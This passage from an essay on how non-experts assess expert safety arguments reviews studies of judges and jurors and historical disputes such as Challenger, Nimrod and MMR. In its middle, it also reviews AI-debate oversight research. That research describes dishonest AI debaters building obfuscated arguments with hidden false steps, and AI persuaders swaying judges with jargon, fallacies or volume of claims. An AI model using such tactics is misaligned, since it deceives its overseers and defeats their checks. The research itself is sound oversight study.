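Judges are also non-experts in science, and American judges have to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked judges whether they would admit testimony about a study that was either sound or had one of three flaws. They would have admitted the sound version 17% of the time, the version without a control group 11%, the version with a confound 17%, and the version with a biased interviewer 24%. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study's quality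 had no clear effect on the judges' decisions. In a national survey by Gatowski and colleagues (2001), only 5% of state judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, meaning whether evidence could prove a theory wrong, and only 4% sufficiently understood error rates.

People who recognise weak evidence may still not act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (2021), mock jurors rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect those ratings. This may be rational, because a verdict depends on the whole case, and one expert's testimony may be a small part of it.

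### Contradictions and unwelcome conclusions

Readers may miss a contradiction, even though it is the easiest flaw to be sure of. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*. They asked 152 Americans to say how strongly they believed eight political claims, and then to rate a 75-word argument for or against each one on a six-point scale. Some arguments were good, while others had a passage in the middle that supported the opposite side. For example, an argument for legal abortion cited women's health and rights, but also included the complaint that abortion treats human lives as disposable. A third group relied on the endorsement of a politician, celebrity or organisation.

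Participants marked arguments down for inconsistency, but not by much. They rated the inconsistent arguments 0.79 points below the good ones, and the appeals to authority another 0.66 points lower. The researchers suggest that readers overlooked the inconsistency because each passage was strong on its own. Earlier work they cite found that people explain inconsistencies away by making extra assumptions. These assumptions are sometimes correct, as when "the works" turns out to include a second building, but they can also hide a real contradiction.

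These were not strict contradictions, because abortion could protect women's health and also make people value life less. An operator, by contrast, can't be both present and absent at two in the morning. Participants also rated the arguments as a whole, and nobody asked them to look for conflicting statements, so their ratings don't show how many would find a contradiction if they tried.

The same experiment measured belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one likes its conclusion. The strongest supporters of a claim rated an argument for it nearly two points higher than the strongest opponents did, a gap about two and a half times the rating penalty for inconsistency. The strongest supporters would therefore rate an inconsistent argument more than a point higher than the strongest opponents would rate a good one.

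But supporters and opponents both preferred the good arguments to the bad ones, and the size of that preference didn't detectably differ between them. This suggests that belief bias mostly changes how willing people are to object, not how well they can tell good arguments from bad. A resident who wants the waterworks closed will probably find more of the real flaws in its safety report, but also object to more of the sound reasoning.

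Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found a similar bias in two experiments. Participants who read a newspaper article about a brain study called the study sound if its result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the identical study if it did not. A councillor can check herself for this bias by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning in a report that found the tank dangerous.

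### Feeling sure

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand something, which makes belief bias more harmful. Nearly 80% of judges in a three-state survey said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them to understand. Wang's workers rated how well they understood each abstract, so their answers show the problem in more detail.

| Reader's understanding of the abstract | Average forecast that the study would replicate | Share that did replicate |
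|---|---|---|
| No idea what it found | 61% | 52% |
| Could make a rough guess | 65% | 44% |
| General idea | 70% | 41% |
| Completely clear | 74% | 32% |

Readers trusted a study more when its abstract seemed clearer, but studies with clearer abstracts were no more reliable. They had replicated less often, though the decline (last column) is weak and may be peculiar to these 89 studies.

In *The Seduction of Easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople easier or harder texts about medical questions. Those who read the easier texts relied more on their own judgment of the claims, although they had not gained any expertise. This finding complicates the UK Ministry of Defence's demand that a safety case be comprehensible. Plain writing lets a councillor see that two premises conflict, but it may also make her too confident in her own judgment of the premises about steel.

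Overconfidence also affects people who reject expert conclusions. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues compared what people knew about scientific issues with what they thought they knew. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus tended to know the least and to believe they knew the most. This correlation doesn't show that overconfidence caused their opposition. The study also concerns people who reject the conclusion of a whole field, which is much more ambitious than pointing out an arithmetic error in one report. Still, the finding is a good reason not to count a critic's certainty as evidence that the critic is right.

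### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Three of these experiments allow rough estimates of both rates. The table counts a failed replication or a flawed study as a flawed item.

| What counts as an objection | Flawed items that drew one | Sound items that drew one |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Hoogeveen's participants expected the study to fail | 4 of 13 (31%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| Hoogeveen's participants were split or expected it to fail | 12 of 13 (92%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
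| Wang's workers gave an average forecast below 50% | 0 of 53 (0%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| A judge refused to admit the testimony | about 83% | 83% |

The judges refused flawed and sound studies equally often, so their refusals did not indicate whether a study was flawed. Their refusal rates are high partly because a judge can refuse testimony for reasons other than bad science, such as irrelevance.

As a group, Hoogeveen's participants did far better and raised no false alarms on the 14 sound studies. That is too few studies to establish that they never raise them, since a group with a true false-alarm rate of 19% would still raise none in 14 about one time in twenty. Nearly half of the participants had also seen how strong the original evidence was, so these figures probably overstate how well unaided readers would do.

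Individuals did worse than the group. An accuracy of 59% on those 27 studies means a typical person's hit rate was only about 17 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, for example 45% against 28%. In the council's example of 1,000 tanks, where sound arguments far outnumber unsound ones, such a person would object to about 298 reports on safe tanks and 22 on unsafe ones, so an objection would raise the estimated risk only from 5% to about 7%.

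All of these figures are for judgments of plausibility or research design. A failed replication isn't the same as an unsound argument, since a careful study can get a misleading result by chance. The experiments give no hit or false-alarm rates for detecting contradictions or wrong sums. A council could measure its members' rates by planting a contradiction in half of a set of old safety reports that engineers have checked, then recording which reports the members object to.

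## Does hearing a critic help a non-expert find the weak premise?

The readers in those tests had to notice the flaws by themselves, but in practice someone who knows more can point them out. Suppose the chlorine tank's neighbours hire their own engineer, who tells the council that premise 3 requires an operator on site at night, while premise 4 assumes everyone has gone home. A councillor who had read both premises without connecting them can now compare them herself. Confirming a flaw usually takes less knowledge than finding it, which is one reason courts let lawyers cross-examine the other side's experts.

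In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using the same idea to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates will usually do best by telling the truth.

### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another the wrong one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

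*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. A councillor who hears only from the company's engineer is also in much the same position, although the engineer is presumably right more than half the time.

The judges began with almost no idea which answer was right. They chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant, and nobody else was there to quote it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. When GPT-4 replaced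 the human experts, debate had no advantage (78% correct, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers and at picking useful quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with two AI debaters. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate made no difference. The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, but more persuasive lone advisers led to fewer.

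These tests suited debate unusually well, because the answer was in the story and the judges could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked.

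### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have used factual questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70% and helped people with mainstream and sceptical views about equally. A single adviser made those with mainstream views less accurate.

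Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser had no clear effect.

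| What people judged | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human experts (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 as expert (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, AI experts (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views (2025) | 63–64% | 56% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar science (2026) | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 49% | 58% |

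The last row is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by about nine points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Their final accuracy of 58% is not much better than guessing. The judges in the story experiments were also a more select group. Michael and colleagues used mostly university debaters and members of the research team, and Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30.

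Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5% by combining several judges' answers by majority vote. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for unaided readers, but a better one after a debate. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

A critic must also know more than the judge to help. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A resident who objects to the tank but knows no more about chlorine than the councillors would probably not improve their verdict.

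### Long arguments with hidden flaws

Even an expert critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into this problem when they held debates about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and illustrated them with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. In a slightly tidied version of their example, a dishonest debater argues that it is prime:

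1. The debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none from X up to its square root. If both claims were true, the number would be prime.
2. The honest debater knows from the quick test that one claim is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies.
3. The dishonest debater splits each range in two, and then splits the halves. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.
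4. If the judge picks one claim to check, it will almost certainly be true.
5. The dishonest debater says that the proof behind the quick test must contain an error too, though nobody can find it.

The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The test's proof is therefore less likely to contain an undiscovered error. But they found no such clue in the physics arguments.

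In their recipe for building these arguments, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, builds on that claim, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly has at least one false premise, and the debater doesn't need to know which premises are false.

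This is why "no one has found the error" can be weak evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose the councillor thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety report is unsound, and that an unsound report has one false step. If the report has 1,000 steps and the residents' engineer has time to check only 50, he will miss the false step 95% of the time. If he finds nothing, the chance that the report is unsound falls only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.8), or about 19%. If the report instead has 20 steps, and he checks them all and has a 90% chance of recognising a false one, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%.

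An honest engineer can also write a report too long for anyone to check. But this is not a reason to dismiss every long argument. An expert's reasoning may be short because it relies on concepts that took years to learn, and a version with steps an outsider could check may be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the same difficulty for AI systems. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument that is either small enough for someone to find a flaw or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. The layered argument about black holes comes closer to the second condition than the 30-step argument about strangelets does.

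They had more success dealing with ambiguity. A dishonest debater would make a vague statement early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. They solved this by saving a copy of the debater at the time of the statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute. A council can't copy its engineer, but it can ask him to define "the works" in writing before anyone mentions the contradiction.

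*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution to the larger problem by giving the critic an easier job. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then challenge a probability it thinks is wrong. Suppose there are ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator rates each at 90%. The prover can't show that any of these figures is too low, because it doesn't know which claim is false. By the estimator's figures, the judge should expect one of the ten claims to be false, so the prover hasn't established its conclusion.

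The mathematical guarantee assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, so that it can produce probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. It also assumes that a true conclusion has a stable argument, meaning one that survives small errors in the probabilities. A chain of 30 necessary steps is not stable. If the steps are independent and the estimator rates each at 98%, the chance that all 30 hold is only 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 55%, unless the prover can show that the ratings should be higher. The method therefore protects judges from false conclusions better than it helps experts to establish true ones. If the residents' engineer can't find the error, he can still use the idea by saying how likely he thinks each premise is and letting the company defend the ones he rates lowest.

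### When the better speaker wins

A critic might also win by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, in written conversations about British policy. Elite debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved them by almost 5 points more. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

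The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. The persuasive effect fell from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but a council may vote the same evening, before the effect fades.

These persuaders had no opponents, so the study is better evidence about consultancy than about debate. Policy opinions also have no answer key, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. But persuaders can still mislead people when they have an opponent. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used jargon,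 extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to earlier information. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right, even though the other side could reply.

The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked, and the researchers kept only debates in which a trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. People were right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% of the time, versus 41% when it spoke second). The stories themselves might explain this difference, since there were only four and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two.

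Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the tricks. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This supports asking the company for its staff rota instead of another speech, though it doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence would help everyone. The council could also give both engineers the same short word limit, as Khan and colleagues did with their debaters, so that neither can win by making more claims than anyone can check.

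### Reasons that outsiders like

Having to convince outsiders can also change what experts do. Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops a criticism of transparency by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned that people who must explain themselves in public will massage the truth. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, and his argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
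2. Non-experts can't grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill, much as the nurses recognised infections before they could say how. Experts who are pressed to justify their actions to outsiders may invent reasons for public use, as O'Neill fears. They may also avoid actions they can't justify, or start choosing actions because they are easy to justify.

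One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, a watchdog that for years rated charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads. Donors could easily understand this measure, so charities cut staff and administration to improve their scores, sometimes until they could no longer work effectively. Similarly, if councillors are impressed that a valve has gone two years without failure, a waterworks engineer may spend the maintenance budget on protecting that record when a corroding weld is the greater danger.

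Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, bias and incompetence, so he doesn't recommend simply trusting experts. He also accepts that transparency is most justified when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect the experts. He thinks demanding it does less harm when outsiders can recognise success for themselves, as they can with a bridge that stays up. Outsiders can't easily recognise success in preventing rare disasters.

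But asking for reasons also does less harm when the disaster is rare, because by Kahneman and Klein's conditions an expert's intuition about rare disasters deserves little trust anyway. The council therefore loses little by requiring an explicit argument about catastrophic leaks, and less than it would by making the engineer justify every decision about a pump.

A critic from the same field can also reduce the distortion. The company's engineer can give his real reasons to the residents' engineer, who can assess them, and the council needs to hear only where the two still disagree. Nguyen regards openness between experts as less intrusive than openness to the public, but he warns that the public must then decide whether to trust the second expert. If the two engineers fully agree after meeting in private, the councillors will have to judge whether the critic found nothing wrong or gave in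 too easily.

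## When have outsiders been right or wrong about experts' premises?

The researchers in those experiments knew the right answers before anyone objected, but in a real dispute about safety, we may not learn the answer for decades. Seven disputes are now old enough for us to ask which premise the outsiders doubted, what they needed to know to doubt it, how the experts replied, and what later evidence showed. Many of the doubters were not simply laypeople, and some knew more than the experts about the disputed premise.

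### Doubts from people who did the work

In the 1970s, British farm workers sprayed scrub with 2,4,5-T, a herbicide that contained traces of a very poisonous dioxin from its manufacture. Their union wanted a ban and collected reports of illness, miscarriage and birth defects among people exposed to the herbicide. The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides reviewed the evidence and concluded that the herbicide was safe when used as directed.

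The sociologist Alan Irwin, who describes the dispute in *Citizen Science* (1995), points to the words "as directed". The workers said that protective clothing was often missing or unbearable in hot weather, and that they couldn't go home when the wind rose if their employer wanted the field finished. The sprayers were better placed than the committee to judge whether they could follow the directions, because that is not a question of toxicology.

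The committee replied that the union's reports didn't show that the herbicide had caused the illnesses. The agriculture minister relied on the committee too, telling Parliament that his department did no research on farm workers and that the committee's "independent, expert members" kept all studies under review (Hansard, 1982). In 1997, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the dioxin as a cause of cancer in humans, and British farmers no longer use 2,4,5-T. The workers were right about the premise, but it remains unproven that the herbicide caused the illnesses in the union's reports, which had no comparison group of people who hadn't sprayed.

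The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, had practical knowledge of a similar kind. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, describes what followed. Lamb samples contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

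The ministry had reason to think three weeks would be enough. A lamb loses half the caesium in its body every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 would reach 1,000 in about a week and 450 in three weeks. This holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Officials expected it to, because caesium binds to clay and then stays out of new grass. But *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* explains that their advice came from studies of clay-rich lowland soils. The hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays mobile and keeps getting into the grass. In July the ministry made the ban indefinite, and the last controls ended in 2012.

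Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers in the late 1980s, found that they doubted the scientists' certainty because their work had taught them to expect surprises, though they had not spotted the mistake about soil chemistry. They also doubted a premise about farming: that they could keep their lambs until the caesium had gone. They knew at once that this was bad advice, because a hill farm has only enough good lowland grass to fatten lambs for about three weeks. Wynne also describes a trial in which scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral would bind the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trial for that reason.

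Officials at first replied with more unqualified reassurance, which lost them the farmers' trust. Scientists from a local research institute did better by admitting what they didn't know. "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" said a farmers' union representative quoted in *The science of the lambs*. The experts' later forecasts needed correcting too. In 2000, edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* reported new research suggesting that soil can release caesium again after binding it. At that time, 389 British farms were still under restrictions.

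The false premise about soil didn't make the lamb dangerous, so this is a good example of a conclusion that was sounder than the argument for it. In 2010 and 2011, the Food Standards Agency measured sheep as they came off the hills and estimated how much radiation people would receive if it lifted all the controls. Even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level. The estimate is weaker evidence about the lamb of 1986, because the caesium had been decaying for 25 years by the time of the measurements.

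In the chlorine report, the engineer assumed that an operator would stop any leak within a minute. Boeing relied on a similar premise for its 737 MAX airliner. Its MCAS software pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

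Airline pilots know how people react in a cockpit full of alarms, so they were well placed to judge the four-second premise. But they had no chance to question it before the first crash, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. When representatives of American Airlines' pilots pressed Boeing executives about the software in November 2018, the executives replied that pilots already had a checklist that would deal with the problem.

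The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance and crew errors for the Lion Air crash, so the premise was not its only cause. But anyone who had seen the premise could have asked how Boeing knew that four seconds was enough time for pilots to respond, and Boeing already had evidence that it wasn't.

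### Doubts that came from checking the record

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he calculated that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

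He then compared the figure with a record of rocket launches compiled by Louis Ullian, a range safety officer. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for new designs failing more often, which brought the rate down to perhaps 1 in 50. He thought very careful selection and inspection of parts might get it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had no crews, and that for a vehicle with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They explained that they preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities because crewed flights had been so successful. Feynman noticed that this was inconsistent, because the officials were citing past flights to justify refusing to estimate the risk from past flights. He also asked why the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers'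 if judgment was the better guide.

The Shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident without losing a vehicle, but this was weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes would have been 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or 79%. The accident was much stronger evidence, and it favored the 1 in 100 figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, but only 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

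Officials had also treated a warning sign as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but only to a third of their radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only when cut one full radius deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman's objection can be understood without knowing anything about rubber. He compared the seals to a bridge that cracks under its normal load. If the crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its designers never meant it to crack at all and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

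But Feynman was an unusual outsider. He had a Nobel Prize in physics, a commission's power to question staff, and engineers who told him what they thought. He was also siding with some experts against others. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure and an independent engineer estimated 1 or 2 in 100, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000. He also trusted some of NASA's work, and judged its system for checking the Shuttle's software to be "of the highest quality".

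Later evidence suggests that even the worried engineers had been too optimistic. In 2011, NASA reassessed the whole programme using what it had learned from 30 years of flights, and put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12 (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). Hamlin (2011) reports in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights. At 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of surviving its first 24 flights, so its early record would have depended heavily on luck.

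NASA's Shuttle manager, John Shannon, told a newspaper that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, collectSPACE reported. That excuses people for not estimating the risk at 1 in 12, but not for estimating it at 1 in 100,000, because Ullian's record was available and one of the earlier risk studies that Benjamin and colleagues list had estimated 1 in 35.

In September 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

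Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had been flying for 30 years. He called this assumption a "big mistake" in a speech to the oil industry (Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, goes through the false premises one at a time.

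| Premise in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the area where this one broke out | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air duct that ignited the fuel was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
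| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

A person with a calculator and the maintenance log could have found the last of these. If the rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. Even if the rate was for a single coupling and each aircraft had 400 of them, it would require eight or nine Nimrods flying day and night.

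The other three required somebody to look at the aircraft or talk to the people who flew and repaired it. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' base helped prepare the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

One defect in the documents was visible without any knowledge of engineering. BAE hadn't finished the work, and had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. But QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without reading BAE's reports, according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

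BAE did not defend the premises. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in its work and apologised. Campaign Against Arms Trade, which campaigns against BAE, reported in *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) that the chairman was asked about the review at a public lecture two weeks later and remarked that only 19 BAE officials had been interviewed for it. The number of interviews has no bearing on whether the aircraft had a fire suppression system.

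Haddon-Cave was not an engineer, but he specialized in aviation law. He had two years, a small team of military and civilian staff, and help from NASA and Britain's aviation and workplace safety regulators. The coroner who held the inquest into the same deaths was also an outsider, but he had less time and technical help, and his criticisms were weaker. He recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave found that the coroner had based this recommendation on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable", the legal standard for reducing risk, and that his view of where the fuel came from did not fit the evidence.

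### Doubts that turned out to be wrong

In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers did not claim to have proved a connection, but Wakefield told a press conference that he favoured separate vaccines. Many parents came to doubt the premise that the authorities had found all of MMR's serious effects.

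Their doubt was understandable. During the epidemic of BSE, a fatal cattle disease, British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, but in 1996 the government had to admit that people had probably caught a human form of the disease. Parents also had a kind of local knowledge, because they knew best when their children had changed. But they couldn't tell from this what had caused the change.

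A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 540,000 children a year have the vaccine early in their second year, one in 200 of them is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at some point in that same year. Then about 2,700 families a year notice signs, and about 100 of them do so in the fortnight after the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect. To detect a real effect, researchers have to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, or children born before the vaccine was introduced with those born after.

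Researchers tested the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. In 1999, Brent Taylor and colleagues examined 498 autistic children in London and found no jump in cases after Britain introduced MMR in 1988. In 2019, a Danish study of more than 650,000 children found that those who had received MMR were no more likely to become autistic than those who had not.

Meanwhile, the share of English two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Measles spreads so easily that health authorities aim for 95% coverage. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008 and about 2,000 in 2012.

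An outsider also helped to expose the original paper. Brian Deer, a journalist with no medical training, found that Wakefield had received money from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. He also found that the paper's descriptions of the children didn't match their medical records. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Deer's doubt, unlike the parents', was about something he could check in documents.

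Some American juries made a related mistake about silicone breast implants. Women sued the manufacturers, saying that leaking silicone had given them connective tissue diseases such as lupus. In 1991, a San Francisco jury awarded one woman $7.3 million against Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer. Juries in other cases found for the manufacturers, but the claims multiplied, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

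The juries had good reason to doubt the manufacturers' premise that their research had shown the implants to be safe. The US Food and Drug Administration doubted it too, and restricted the implants in 1992 because the makers had not provided enough evidence of safety. But a jury that awarded damages for lupus also had to conclude that silicone had probably caused the disease. That judgment requires epidemiology, so the jurors had to choose between rival expert witnesses.

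As the physician Marcia Angell pointed out in *Science on Trial* (1996), if a million American women had implants and 1% of all women had connective tissue disease, about 10,000 women would have both by coincidence. A lawyer could therefore find many sincere and very sick plaintiffs, whether or not silicone had caused their disease. In 1994, researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women with implants to 1,498 women without them. Connective tissue disease had developed at the same rate in both groups, in five women with implants and ten without. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed all the evidence in 1999 and found no convincing sign that implants caused diseases throughout the body. It found frequent local problems, such as ruptures and hardened scar tissue.

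But the experts had not found every danger. In 2011, the Food and Drug Administration warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, and later research confirmed it. By July 2019, the agency knew of 573 cases worldwide and 33 deaths, and it asked Allergan to recall the type of implant involved in most of them. The cancer is mainly associated with a rough outer surface, and women with saline implants have developed it too, so it doesn't vindicate the juries, who blamed silicone for different diseases. But it does show that experts can call a product safe when their evidence covers only some of its risks. A study of 749 women can provide some evidence about lupus, but it is too small to reveal much about a cancer that affects one woman in many thousands.

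### What the successful doubts have in common

The doubters did better when they rejected a premise than when they proposed a new cause of harm.

| Case | Was the doubted premise false? | Did the harm occur? |
|---|---|---|
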